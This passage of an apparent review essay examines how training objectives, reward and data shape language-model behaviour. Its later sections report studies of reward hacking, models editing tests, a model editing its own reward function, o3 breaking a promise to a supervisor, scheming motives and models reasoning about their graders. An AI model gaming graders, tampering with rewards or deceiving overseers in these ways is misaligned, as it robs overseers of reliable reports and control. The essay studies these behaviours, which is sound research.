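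The weights in this example change as the errors change, and the weights for the $1-p$ loss also change during training. The gradient of that loss is the log-loss gradient multiplied by $p$, so each step is a log-loss step in which every target token is weighted by the model's current probability for it. At $p=0.7$, "mat" gets a weight of 0.7 and the alternative gets 0.3, which moves the optimal probability of "mat" to about 0.84. Recalculating the weights from 0.84 moves it to about 0.93, and further repetitions move it towards 1. Reweighting the data can therefore exactly replace the change of loss at each step, but no single reweighted dataset corresponds to the whole run.

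If an objective has one best distribution, a developer could still get the same optimum by using ordinary log loss on a fixed dataset drawn from that distribution. However, someone must already know the best distribution to produce the dataset, so the information still comes from the original objective. Moving that information into the dataset means the data gets credit for the model's behaviour, even though the same information shaped it.

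Reinforcement learning fits this pattern more closely than one might expect. The objective is the average reward, $J=\sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o)$, where $\pi(o)$ is the model's probability of writing response $o$. Since the gradient of $\pi$ equals $\pi$ times the gradient of $\log\pi$,

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\,[\,r(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o)\,]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(o)$ is the direction in which ordinary next-token training on $o$ would move the weights. A step of reinforcement learning is therefore a supervised step on the model's own response, multiplied by the reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning with positive rewards on a stored set of responses is equivalent to minimizing log loss on a reweighted dataset, where each response's weight is proportional to its frequency times its reward. Supervised fine-tuning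 is the special case in which every reward is 1.

The match does not hold in other cases. If a fixed set of responses all earn a reward of 1, training makes the model more likely to produce them. But if the model writes the responses itself and they all earn 1, the updates cancel on average and leave the model unchanged.

Negative rewards cause a different problem, since no dataset can contain a negative number of copies of a response. On stored responses, a model can raise the objective without limit by driving the probability of a single bad response towards zero. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, the plain method lost accuracy as the model's own responses diverged from the stored ones. Their remedy reduces a bad response's effect on training as that response becomes less likely.

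### Preference data inside the reward

A reward model is a network trained on people's preferences, and developers usually build it from an existing language model. When it supplies the reward, the training objective itself depends on data. The reference answers that a fixed rule uses to check outputs are data too.

A reward model depends on its base model's pretraining data as well as on the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. They asked each model, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained reward models on both families with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of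 "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". Across the ten models, those based on Llama ranked words about personal achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families with identical settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that was not enough when they compared a third family, Qwen, with the other two. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text and may have preserved its biases too.

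Llama and Gemma differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Still, two developers could use the same preferences and training loss and end up with different rewards. Because the reward depends on preference data, pretraining data and architecture, explaining a chatbot's behaviour by "its reward" can't show that the objective matters more than they do.

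### The optimum with a penalty

Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}[r(o)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Define a distribution

$$\pi^*(o)=\frac{\pi_0(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}}{Z}$$

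where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(o)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(o)}{\pi_0(o)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best model. Dymetman (2026) gives a proof of this kind in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

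*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating on evidence, with the starting model as the prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. On this view, reinforcement learning revises a model that pretraining has already formed. Direct preference optimisation solves the same formula for the reward, so the preference pairs can train the language model directly, without a separate reward model. This is another case of the same information entering training in a different way.

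Suppose one response earns a reward 1 higher than every other response. The formula multiplies its odds (its probability divided by the probability of all other responses) by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. A response that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so it ends at $7.4/(7.4+99)$, or about 7%, with the stronger penalty ($\beta=0.5$) and at about 99.6% with the weaker one ($\beta=0.1$).

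| Starting probability | Starting log-odds | Optimum at β = 0.5 (adds 2) | Optimum at β = 0.1 (adds 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 88% | 99.995% |
| 1% | −4.6 | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | −13.8 | About 7 in a million | 2.2% |

Under the same reward and penalty, one response becomes nearly certain and another ends up at about 2%, entirely because of the starting model. A response with a starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

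For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels, and the logarithm of their odds becomes a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

Lewontin's objection that interacting causes have no separate shares doesn't apply on this scale, because the contributions of the starting model and the reward simply add. For the response that starts at 1%, the starting model contributes −4.6 and the reward contributes 2 or 10. The two do interact on the probability scale. At $\beta=0.5$, the reward adds about 38 percentage points to a response that starts at 50% but only about 6 to one that starts at 1%. Both scales are valid, but a user who wants to know how often a model will give some response needs probabilities. Even where the contributions add, they don't separate the objective from the data, since data shaped the starting model and often the reward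 too.

When two responses earn equal rewards, the last term is zero and their relative probabilities don't change. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that, even with a weaker penalty, a rare correct answer remains rare compared with a common correct answer.

This matters most when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers, to which the starting model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. Without a penalty, every model that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward of 1, whether it always gives the same one or uses all three, so the reward alone doesn't determine which model is best. With a penalty, the optimum approaches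 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for the correct answers and zero for the others as the penalty weakens toward zero. The reward thus restricts the model to correct answers, while the proportions among them come from the starting model.

Some recent methods drop the penalty, which removes the starting model from the formula for the optimum. The starting model still determines which responses the model tries first, and so which ones it can learn from.

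### Models that miss the optimum

All these results concern an ideal that a real network may not be able to reach. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, note that the set of predictions a network can represent is unlikely to contain the true probabilities. Different proper losses can then favour different predictions. For example, if a model can answer only 0 or 10% and an event happens 1% of the time, squared error favours 0, which is closer to the true probability. Log loss favours 10%, because the loss is infinite if the model answers 0 and the event happens. When capacity is limited, the choice of proper loss therefore matters again, as does the architecture that sets the limits.

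Błasiok and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that holds even when a model is far from the best possible predictor. If no smooth adjustment of the model's predictions would lower a proper loss by much, the model must be close to calibrated. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this reasoning to language models before fine-tuning. If an easily learned adjustment could have lowered the loss, training would probably have made it, so the model should already be nearly calibrated.

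The loss explains calibration, which models trained on very different data can share. But calibrated predictions aren't necessarily useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Limited capacity can also stop rewards and data from being interchangeable. Fan shows that collecting responses from the starting model, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$ and training on them with log loss ideally gives the same $\pi^*$. But this method minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, while reinforcement learning with the penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. If the network can't match $\pi^*$, the policy that minimises one may not minimise the other.

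In Dymetman's example with five answers, one imperfect model is correct 93% of the time and keeps almost the right proportions among the correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When the penalty is weak enough, the second model scores higher on the objective. Dymetman argues that real training loses variety this way, because developers weaken the penalty to get more correct answers, and a limited network gets them by concentrating its probability on a few of them.

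Training also stops before the network reaches even the best predictions it could make. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score. Log loss improved fastest and gave the best results, and the Brier score did worst. They suggest this happened because log loss has larger gradients early in training and because they kept settings that other researchers had chosen for log loss.

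In fine-tuning, the ranking reversed. Training LLaMA-7B to follow instructions with either alternative raised its average translation score by more than 3 points over log loss. In a further test, switching a translation model already trained on log loss to the Brier score improved its Brier score but made its log score markedly worse. The model therefore had not reached the optimum before the switch, because all proper scores are at their best there and none could have improved.

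The gap can be much wider in reinforcement learning. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum gives a probability of 2.2% to a response that starts at one in a million. But a run that samples 100,000 responses from the starting model has only about a 10% chance of producing that response, and so of rewarding it.

### Inputs outside the data

The loss is an average over the training data, so it places no direct constraint on what a model does with other inputs. Suppose a program must learn a rule from three examples, in which 1 gives 1, 2 gives 2 and 3 gives 3. The rules $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=x+(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ both fit perfectly, but at $x=4$ the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. Switching between log loss, squared error and absolute error wouldn't favour either rule, because both are perfect on the data. A program that can fit only straight lines will learn the first. A more flexible program could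 learn either, depending on its architecture, starting weights and optimiser. A fourth example at $x=4$ would determine the output there, but rules that fit all four examples could still differ at $x=5$.

Large networks have the same problem on a far larger scale. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and that they will then behave differently in new situations. In their account, patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, which determines how it generalises. They describe supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation as ways of shaping the data that a model effectively trains on. They conclude that making AI systems do what people want requires a theory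 of how data produce structure, because tests cover only the situations someone thought to test.

Describing these methods as data shaping is right, because data and losses convert so easily into each other. For the same reason, it is no argument against describing them as changes to the objective.

Their more distinctive argument is that training can favour a simpler solution even when a more accurate one exists. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. The theory treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which each region of possible weights has a probability that changes as examples arrive. Take a simple solution $u$ and a complex solution $v$ that fits the data better. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the amount by which the average loss of $u$ exceeds that of $v$, and let $\Delta\lambda$ be the amount by which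 $v$ exceeds $u$ in complexity. After $n$ examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{near }u)}{P(\text{near }v)}\approx \Delta\lambda\,\log n-\Delta\ell\;n$$

The advantage of simplicity grows with the logarithm of $n$, while the advantage of accuracy grows with $n$ itself. Simplicity therefore wins as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

With invented values of 10 for the complexity gap and 0.01 for the loss gap, the simple solution is more probable until there are about 9,100 training examples. With a loss gap of 0.001, it stays more probable until about 117,000. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases in which the accurate solution is the behaviour developers want and the simple one is a shortcut that agrees with it on most training examples. Training could then settle on the shortcut even if the data made the desired behaviour the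 unique optimum.

This theory describes Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Training first approached a simpler solution, then moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training problems. This order fits the formula, although here the simpler solution was the one that worked on new problems. The experiment makes the comparison with Bayesian inference plausible for small models, but doesn't show that large language models follow the same rule.

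The formula also gives the data a less exclusive role than the paper's title suggests. The complexity $\lambda$ measures how efficiently a particular network can approximate a particular dataset, so it depends on the architecture too, and $\ell$ is the log loss, so the formula also depends on the objective. A different architecture could make the shortcut the more complex of the two solutions. The paper's argument supports the claim that data matter, but the stronger claim that only the dataset matters needs experiments that vary the other parts of training.

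## Whether reinforcement learning makes reward the model's goal

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more likely, and many people conclude that it makes reward the model's goal. If they are right, the training objective is privileged in explaining behaviour because the model pursues it. The objective would then also explain what the model does on inputs that training never covered, which the formula for the best-scoring model cannot do.

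In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce a "reward optimiser", meaning a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it cannot have both.

### Turner's argument

In the policy-gradient formula, the reward multiplies the step that makes a response more likely. The training program applies the reward after the model has finished the response, and the model usually never receives it as input. The formula does not require the network to represent reward, let alone have it as a goal.

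Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste strengthens whatever thoughts led to eating the pizza, such as that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see everyone. If someone had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would come to think more about reward. But reward doesn't create that thought, and if the thought is absent, training strengthens whatever else led to the action.

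Another example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner argues that even if the robot worked out what the button does, it wouldn't seize it, because training has strengthened decisions about rubbish, and a robot that trained itself to press buttons would put less rubbish away. Beyond the mechanics of training, this part of the argument assumes that the robot already has a settled aim, foresees how further training would change it, and acts to prevent that.

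Textbooks prove that some algorithms find the behaviour with the most reward. One of these, value iteration, estimates the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each estimate using the values of the situations that can follow. After enough rounds, a large reward in one place affects the agent's choices everywhere. Turner remarks that people who learned this way would have to cross the world for a rewarding drug they had never tried. These proofs assume that learning covers every action in every situation, and no real-world agent can explore that much.

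Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that seeks reward, because training selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a similar case in practice, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Turner also uses evolution as a counterexample, as Scott Alexander did against the idea that language models aim only at prediction.

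In slides on reward in human minds, the philosopher de Font Reaulx similarly distinguishes a signal that updates the mind from a value that the mind tries to achieve, and asks whether one thing can be both. Turner thinks reward can be both for an AI, but that training on reward doesn't by itself make the AI try to achieve it.

These arguments show that training a model on reward doesn't necessarily make reward its goal, but they don't show that reward optimisers are unlikely. Selection favours none of the candidate aims if they all lead to the same reward throughout training. But if a faulty grader passes some wrong answers, a model that aims at passing will get more reward than one that aims at being right. The comparison with evolution is also loose, because our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into an aim.

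### Systems that plan or track reward

In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods. These adjust the probabilities of a system's actions directly, without a model of each action's consequences. They include the usual methods for training language models, but not planning algorithms.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how promising each position is. The writer Gwern objected that such a program does pursue its reward, which is winning, because the network's estimates only save time and more search replaces them with actual wins and losses. Such Go programs give up territory when they are ahead if that makes victory safer, because their reward doesn't depend on the margin. Turner expects that even here the estimates may reflect something that merely correlated with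 winning, and suggests that the answer depends on how much of the computation is search. Gwern must be right if search is unlimited, but the network's errors can still determine the move when search is shallow.

Gwern's other objection concerns policy gradients. A machine might have two levers, of which only the left usually pays. A simple network with no memory learns to pull left and keeps pulling left after someone swaps the levers. A different network could be trained with the same algorithm on a machine whose levers swap from time to time, with the record of its past payments as input. It can learn to change levers after a run of failures, and can still do so once its weights are frozen.

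Suppose the left lever gives a reward 80% of the time before a swap and 20% after. A failure is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 99, three failures in a row raise them to 64 to 99 and a fourth raises them to 256 to 99, so the network should switch levers after the fourth. Training for reward favours weights that make the network behave as if it did this calculation.

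So policy gradient training, which does no planning, can produce a system that follows reward wherever it moves. But both networks learned from the same kind of reward through the same algorithm. They differed in architecture, which determined what they could take in, and in data, specifically whether the levers swapped during training.

### Specification gaming and reward optimisation

Language models now often cheat on their tasks, which is usually called "reward hacking", and people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. Turner answered in a later essay that the term covers two things. In specification gaming, a model scores well by an unintended route, for example by writing the expected outputs of each test into its code. In reward optimisation, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that computes it. Turner holds that nearly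 all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming.

The distinction concerns why a model acts, so its behaviour often can't settle which of the two is happening. A model that hardcodes test answers may be repeating a trick that worked in training, or it may be working out what its grader will accept. Its written reasoning can be ambiguous too. Turner lists four readings of a sentence in which a model says it should do something to get higher reward:

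- it uses "reward" loosely to mean doing well;
- it repeats the way AIs reason in texts it learned from;
- it wants reward as a means to something else;
- it wants reward for itself.

Only the last contradicts the original essay.

As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards editing its own reward function. Claude edited it in 8 of 33,000 trials, so tampering was rare in that setting. But a model can also pursue reward without tampering, and Turner acknowledges that nobody had a reliable test for whether models do this.

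Turner has also withdrawn one argument. The original essay assumed that a system wouldn't know about reward early in reinforcement learning, so other aims would form first. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that starts from random weights, but a language model has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. By the essay's own logic, such a model could come to seek reward because of its pretraining data. Turner adds that models may learn from this data that clever AIs chase reward, and then do the same.

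Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser, and has published what evidence would show this prediction to be wrong. Across varied tasks, a system would have to choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Both behaviours would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.

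These conditions are hard to meet. A model that always preferred reward to finished work would fit the 2022 definition, but if it never interfered with the reward signal, the prediction would still stand.

Turner's second prediction is about whether the data or the reward causes the behaviour. It fails only if the first prediction fails and at least one of three other conditions holds: the behaviour also appears in a model that was not trained on text about AI, it persists after researchers remove the stereotype of the badly behaved AI, or credible analysis attributes it to reinforcement learning alone. The most direct test would be to change the data and keep the reward the same.

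### Motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to predict which motives training will favour. They ask which patterns of thought would lead a model to act in ways that make training keep those patterns. Very different motives can meet this condition equally well. The table also includes the aim that developers intend.

| Motive | Why it earns reward in training | When it could lead to different behaviour |
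|---|---|---|
| The intended aim | The grader approves of good work | The grader would approve of bad work |
| Reward-seeking | It targets the grader's approval directly | No grader is present, or the grader is mistaken |
| Scheming | High reward gets the model deployed, where it can pursue long-term aims | The model has a chance to gain power |
| A patchwork of narrow aims | Each one went along with reward, like passing tests or flattering users | The situation is unfamiliar |

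*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are about as plausible, or more so, and carry different risks.

A simplified calculation shows why the reward can't choose among motives that earn the same amount. Suppose a model reasons about its grader on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and earns an average reward of $a$ when it does and $b$ when it doesn't. Its overall average is

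$$J = p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

If training adjusts the log-odds $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the push on this habit is

$$\frac{dJ}{ds}=p(1-p)(a-b)$$

When $a=b$, training doesn't push the habit up or down on average, so it stays about as common as it was at the start. The same is true at the optimum with a penalty, because equally rewarded responses keep their original odds.

When reasoning about the grader does increase reward, how strongly training reinforces it still depends on how often the model already does it. If such reasoning raises the average reward by 0.1, the push towards it is about 0.001 when the model does it on 1% of attempts and 0.025 when it does it on half of them. Pretraining that makes such reasoning more common therefore makes it grow faster under the same reward. A real network has no single parameter that controls this habit, but the effect of training still depends on what the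 model already does.

Training on varied tasks may favour reward-seeking. A trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced only on those tasks, while working out what the grader rewards could help on nearly all of them. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning for this reason. It might not grow if specific skills are easier to learn than predicting what graders reward.

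### Models that reason about their graders

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined this growth in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt.

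Metagaming became more common over this period, in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose steadily even in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

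Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no matching general rise in bad behaviour. In one test that gave the model a reason to falsify its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it began. They also found no sign of the malicious persona that other researchers have linked to emergent misalignment.

The training between this stage and o3's release reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test that tempted the model to falsify logs. Misaligned actions in the second test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about its grader in that test or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

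Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's evidence from inside its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward.

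*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which a prompt asks for one thing and a hint shows that the grader rewards another. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early and released versions. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. Warnings that people would review its reasoning reduced the behaviour but didn't end it, and the model sometimes treated the warning as a bluff.

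Readers of that post disagreed about the motive. One argued that a scheming model would hide such behaviour, so o3 must want reward on the current task. Someone replied that minor cheating rarely stops a company from releasing a model, so a scheming model could also cheat without much risk. That reply seems right. The test is also weak because the model may read a hint in the prompt as part of its instructions, or as a trap.

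### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned a model on invented documents to change its beliefs about its grader without mentioning those beliefs in the prompt.

The researchers first described a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. A language model turned each side of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, articles and papers. One copy of the model being studied trained on documents in which, for example, the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users like loops. Another copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each authority liked but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't simply imitate. Both copies then did the same programming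 tasks.

The measurement is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

$R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing authority, and the subscripts show which style each prefers. A positive gap means that the model's code follows the grader. The experiment includes an opposing authority because, in early trials, models that learned only one authority's preference treated the others as sharing it, so a model whose goal was to please users would also have followed the grader.

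Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

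They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different points in the same capabilities training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew in each case from the early checkpoint to the late one. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of longer, more realistic exercises.

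Another experiment made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model needed a supervisor's permission to do a coding job, and could get it only by promising never to use a tool that the job required. Some copies had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

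| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 9% | 87% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The large change came from the documents in which the grader valued honesty, after which the late checkpoint kept its promise nearly every time. A test about falsifying regulatory reports showed the same contrast between checkpoints.

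Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks with reinforcement learning. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Both increases come from one coding style on short tasks. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something broader than how to edit tests. The smaller effect in Kimi is hard to interpret, since documents about OpenAI may have less effect on another company's model.

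### How far the measurements can be trusted

The gap between 16 and 78 points is too large to be noise. Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run five times on a smaller model, using largely overlapping documents, and the results differed by at most about 6 points.

A more serious worry is that the late checkpoint might simply make better use of the documents. It did mention them more often in its reasoning. When the researchers counted only the coding-style samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still very probably grew. But on each of ten added sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, which weakens the check.

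In its reasoning on the coding tasks, o3 wrote almost entirely about the grader's preferences and hardly ever about those of users or leadership, although every checkpoint could recall the documents accurately when asked. So in many cases the model may never have thought of the users' wishes, rather than weighing and rejecting them. That is still sensitivity to the grader, but it is less like choosing the grader over the users. Højmark and colleagues do print a transcript in which the model recalls that leadership forbids breaking commitments and then breaks one anyway, but they picked it as a striking example.

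Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the preferences in the prompt. The gap then didn't grow between the early and late checkpoints, and in many comparisons it shrank. They attribute this to late models recognising such prompts as tests and following instructions in prompts less closely. Both are likely, but one of their reasons for distrusting the prompt method is that it didn't show the rise they expected. The evidence that sensitivity to the grader grows during o3's training therefore depends mainly on the document method and comes from a single training run.

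### What this does to Turner's claim

The results support Turner's point that reward doesn't automatically become a model's goal. The early checkpoint of o3 was also trained on reward, yet its promises depended much less on what it believed the grader wanted. Models trained on reward differ in how much they seek it, so this has to be measured.

These results count against the 2022 essay's confident claim that reward-focused thinking would stay secondary. They fit much better with the revised view that pretrained models already have thoughts about reward and that training can strengthen them. They don't contradict Turner's formal prediction, because breaking the promise completes the task without changing the reward signal. A rate of 87% in one scenario also doesn't show a preference across varied tasks.

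*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. For example, a Claude model that oversells its work may agree that the user dislikes this and then do it again, which makes little sense if it is trying to please anyone. Reflexes alone can't explain the o3 experiment, where a change of belief changed the behaviour without any new reward. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they think the grader wants, but holds that this depends on the context and is much less common in everyday use. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so the disagreement is partly about how often each pattern occurs.

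The experiments can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it as a means. Either would keep the promise when the grader rewards honesty and break it when the grader rewards finishing. To tell them apart, researchers would need a model that believes approval can no longer affect its training, its deployment or anything else it might want. If it still worked for approval, that would suggest it values approval for its own sake. Instilling such a belief would be hard, since o3 doubted even plain statements that people would review its reasoning.

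The experiments also don't show that the reward alone produced the behaviour. The two copies of the late checkpoint had the same history of rewards, yet one broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. They differed only in the documents that the researchers had trained them on, using the ordinary next-token loss. The late checkpoint differed from the early one in having had more reinforcement learning, which includes the tasks and the model's own responses as well as the reward. That further training raised promise-breaking by 47 points under one set of documents and lowered it by 15 under the other. Whether more reinforcement learning made o3 less honest therefore depends on what the model believed about its grader.

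## Experiments that keep the data and change the architecture or the loss

Two copies of o3 with the same history of rewards behaved in opposite ways after reading different documents. A well-known blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (Betker, 2023), makes a much stronger claim for data. After almost a year of training models at OpenAI, Betker wrote that nearly every model trained on one dataset "converges to the same point", given enough weights and training time, and that large image models built in different ways end up producing the same images. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else".

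Betker gives no measurements, so the claim is an experienced practitioner's impression. It also assumes that the network has enough weights and trains for long enough, and neither condition concerns the dataset. Under those conditions the claim has some mathematical support, because all strictly proper scoring rules have the same optimum, and a model that reached it would match the data whatever its design. But real networks stop short of the optimum, and people use them on inputs that the data never covered. To find out how much other factors matter in these cases, researchers have to keep the data fixed and change something else.

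### Different networks that produce the same images

During training, a diffusion model learns to estimate the noise that has been added to real images, usually with squared error as the loss. To make a new image, it starts from pure random noise and removes a little at a time. If the removal involves no further randomness, the starting noise fully determines the image a given model makes, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare their images.

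Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven models trained on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Six were U-Nets, which rely mainly on convolutions (small filters that slide across the image and apply the same weights everywhere), and one was a transformer. The models also differed in how noise was added, in their losses, and in whether they learned from scratch or by imitating another model. The researchers gave each pair of models the same 10,000 starting noises and counted how often a copy-detection program rated the two resulting images as close matches. Even the least similar pair matched about 70% of the time.

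This is good evidence for Betker's observation. Models trained on non-overlapping parts of a dataset still produced very similar pictures in an experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, described in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026). The paper attributes this partly to simple statistics. Over a wide range of noise levels, the networks' outputs are close to those derived from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the data. That distribution uses only the average image and the correlations between pixels, which are nearly the same in two halves of a large dataset.

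However, the agreement also depends on the training method. Zhang and colleagues found no such agreement between two generative adversarial networks trained on CIFAR-10. A network of this kind is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The result doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' inference that these models learn the data distribution poorly, because two such models could produce the same range of images from different starting noises. Their objective doesn't specify which noise should become which image. In a diffusion model, the data and the noising procedure together determine the ideal assignment.

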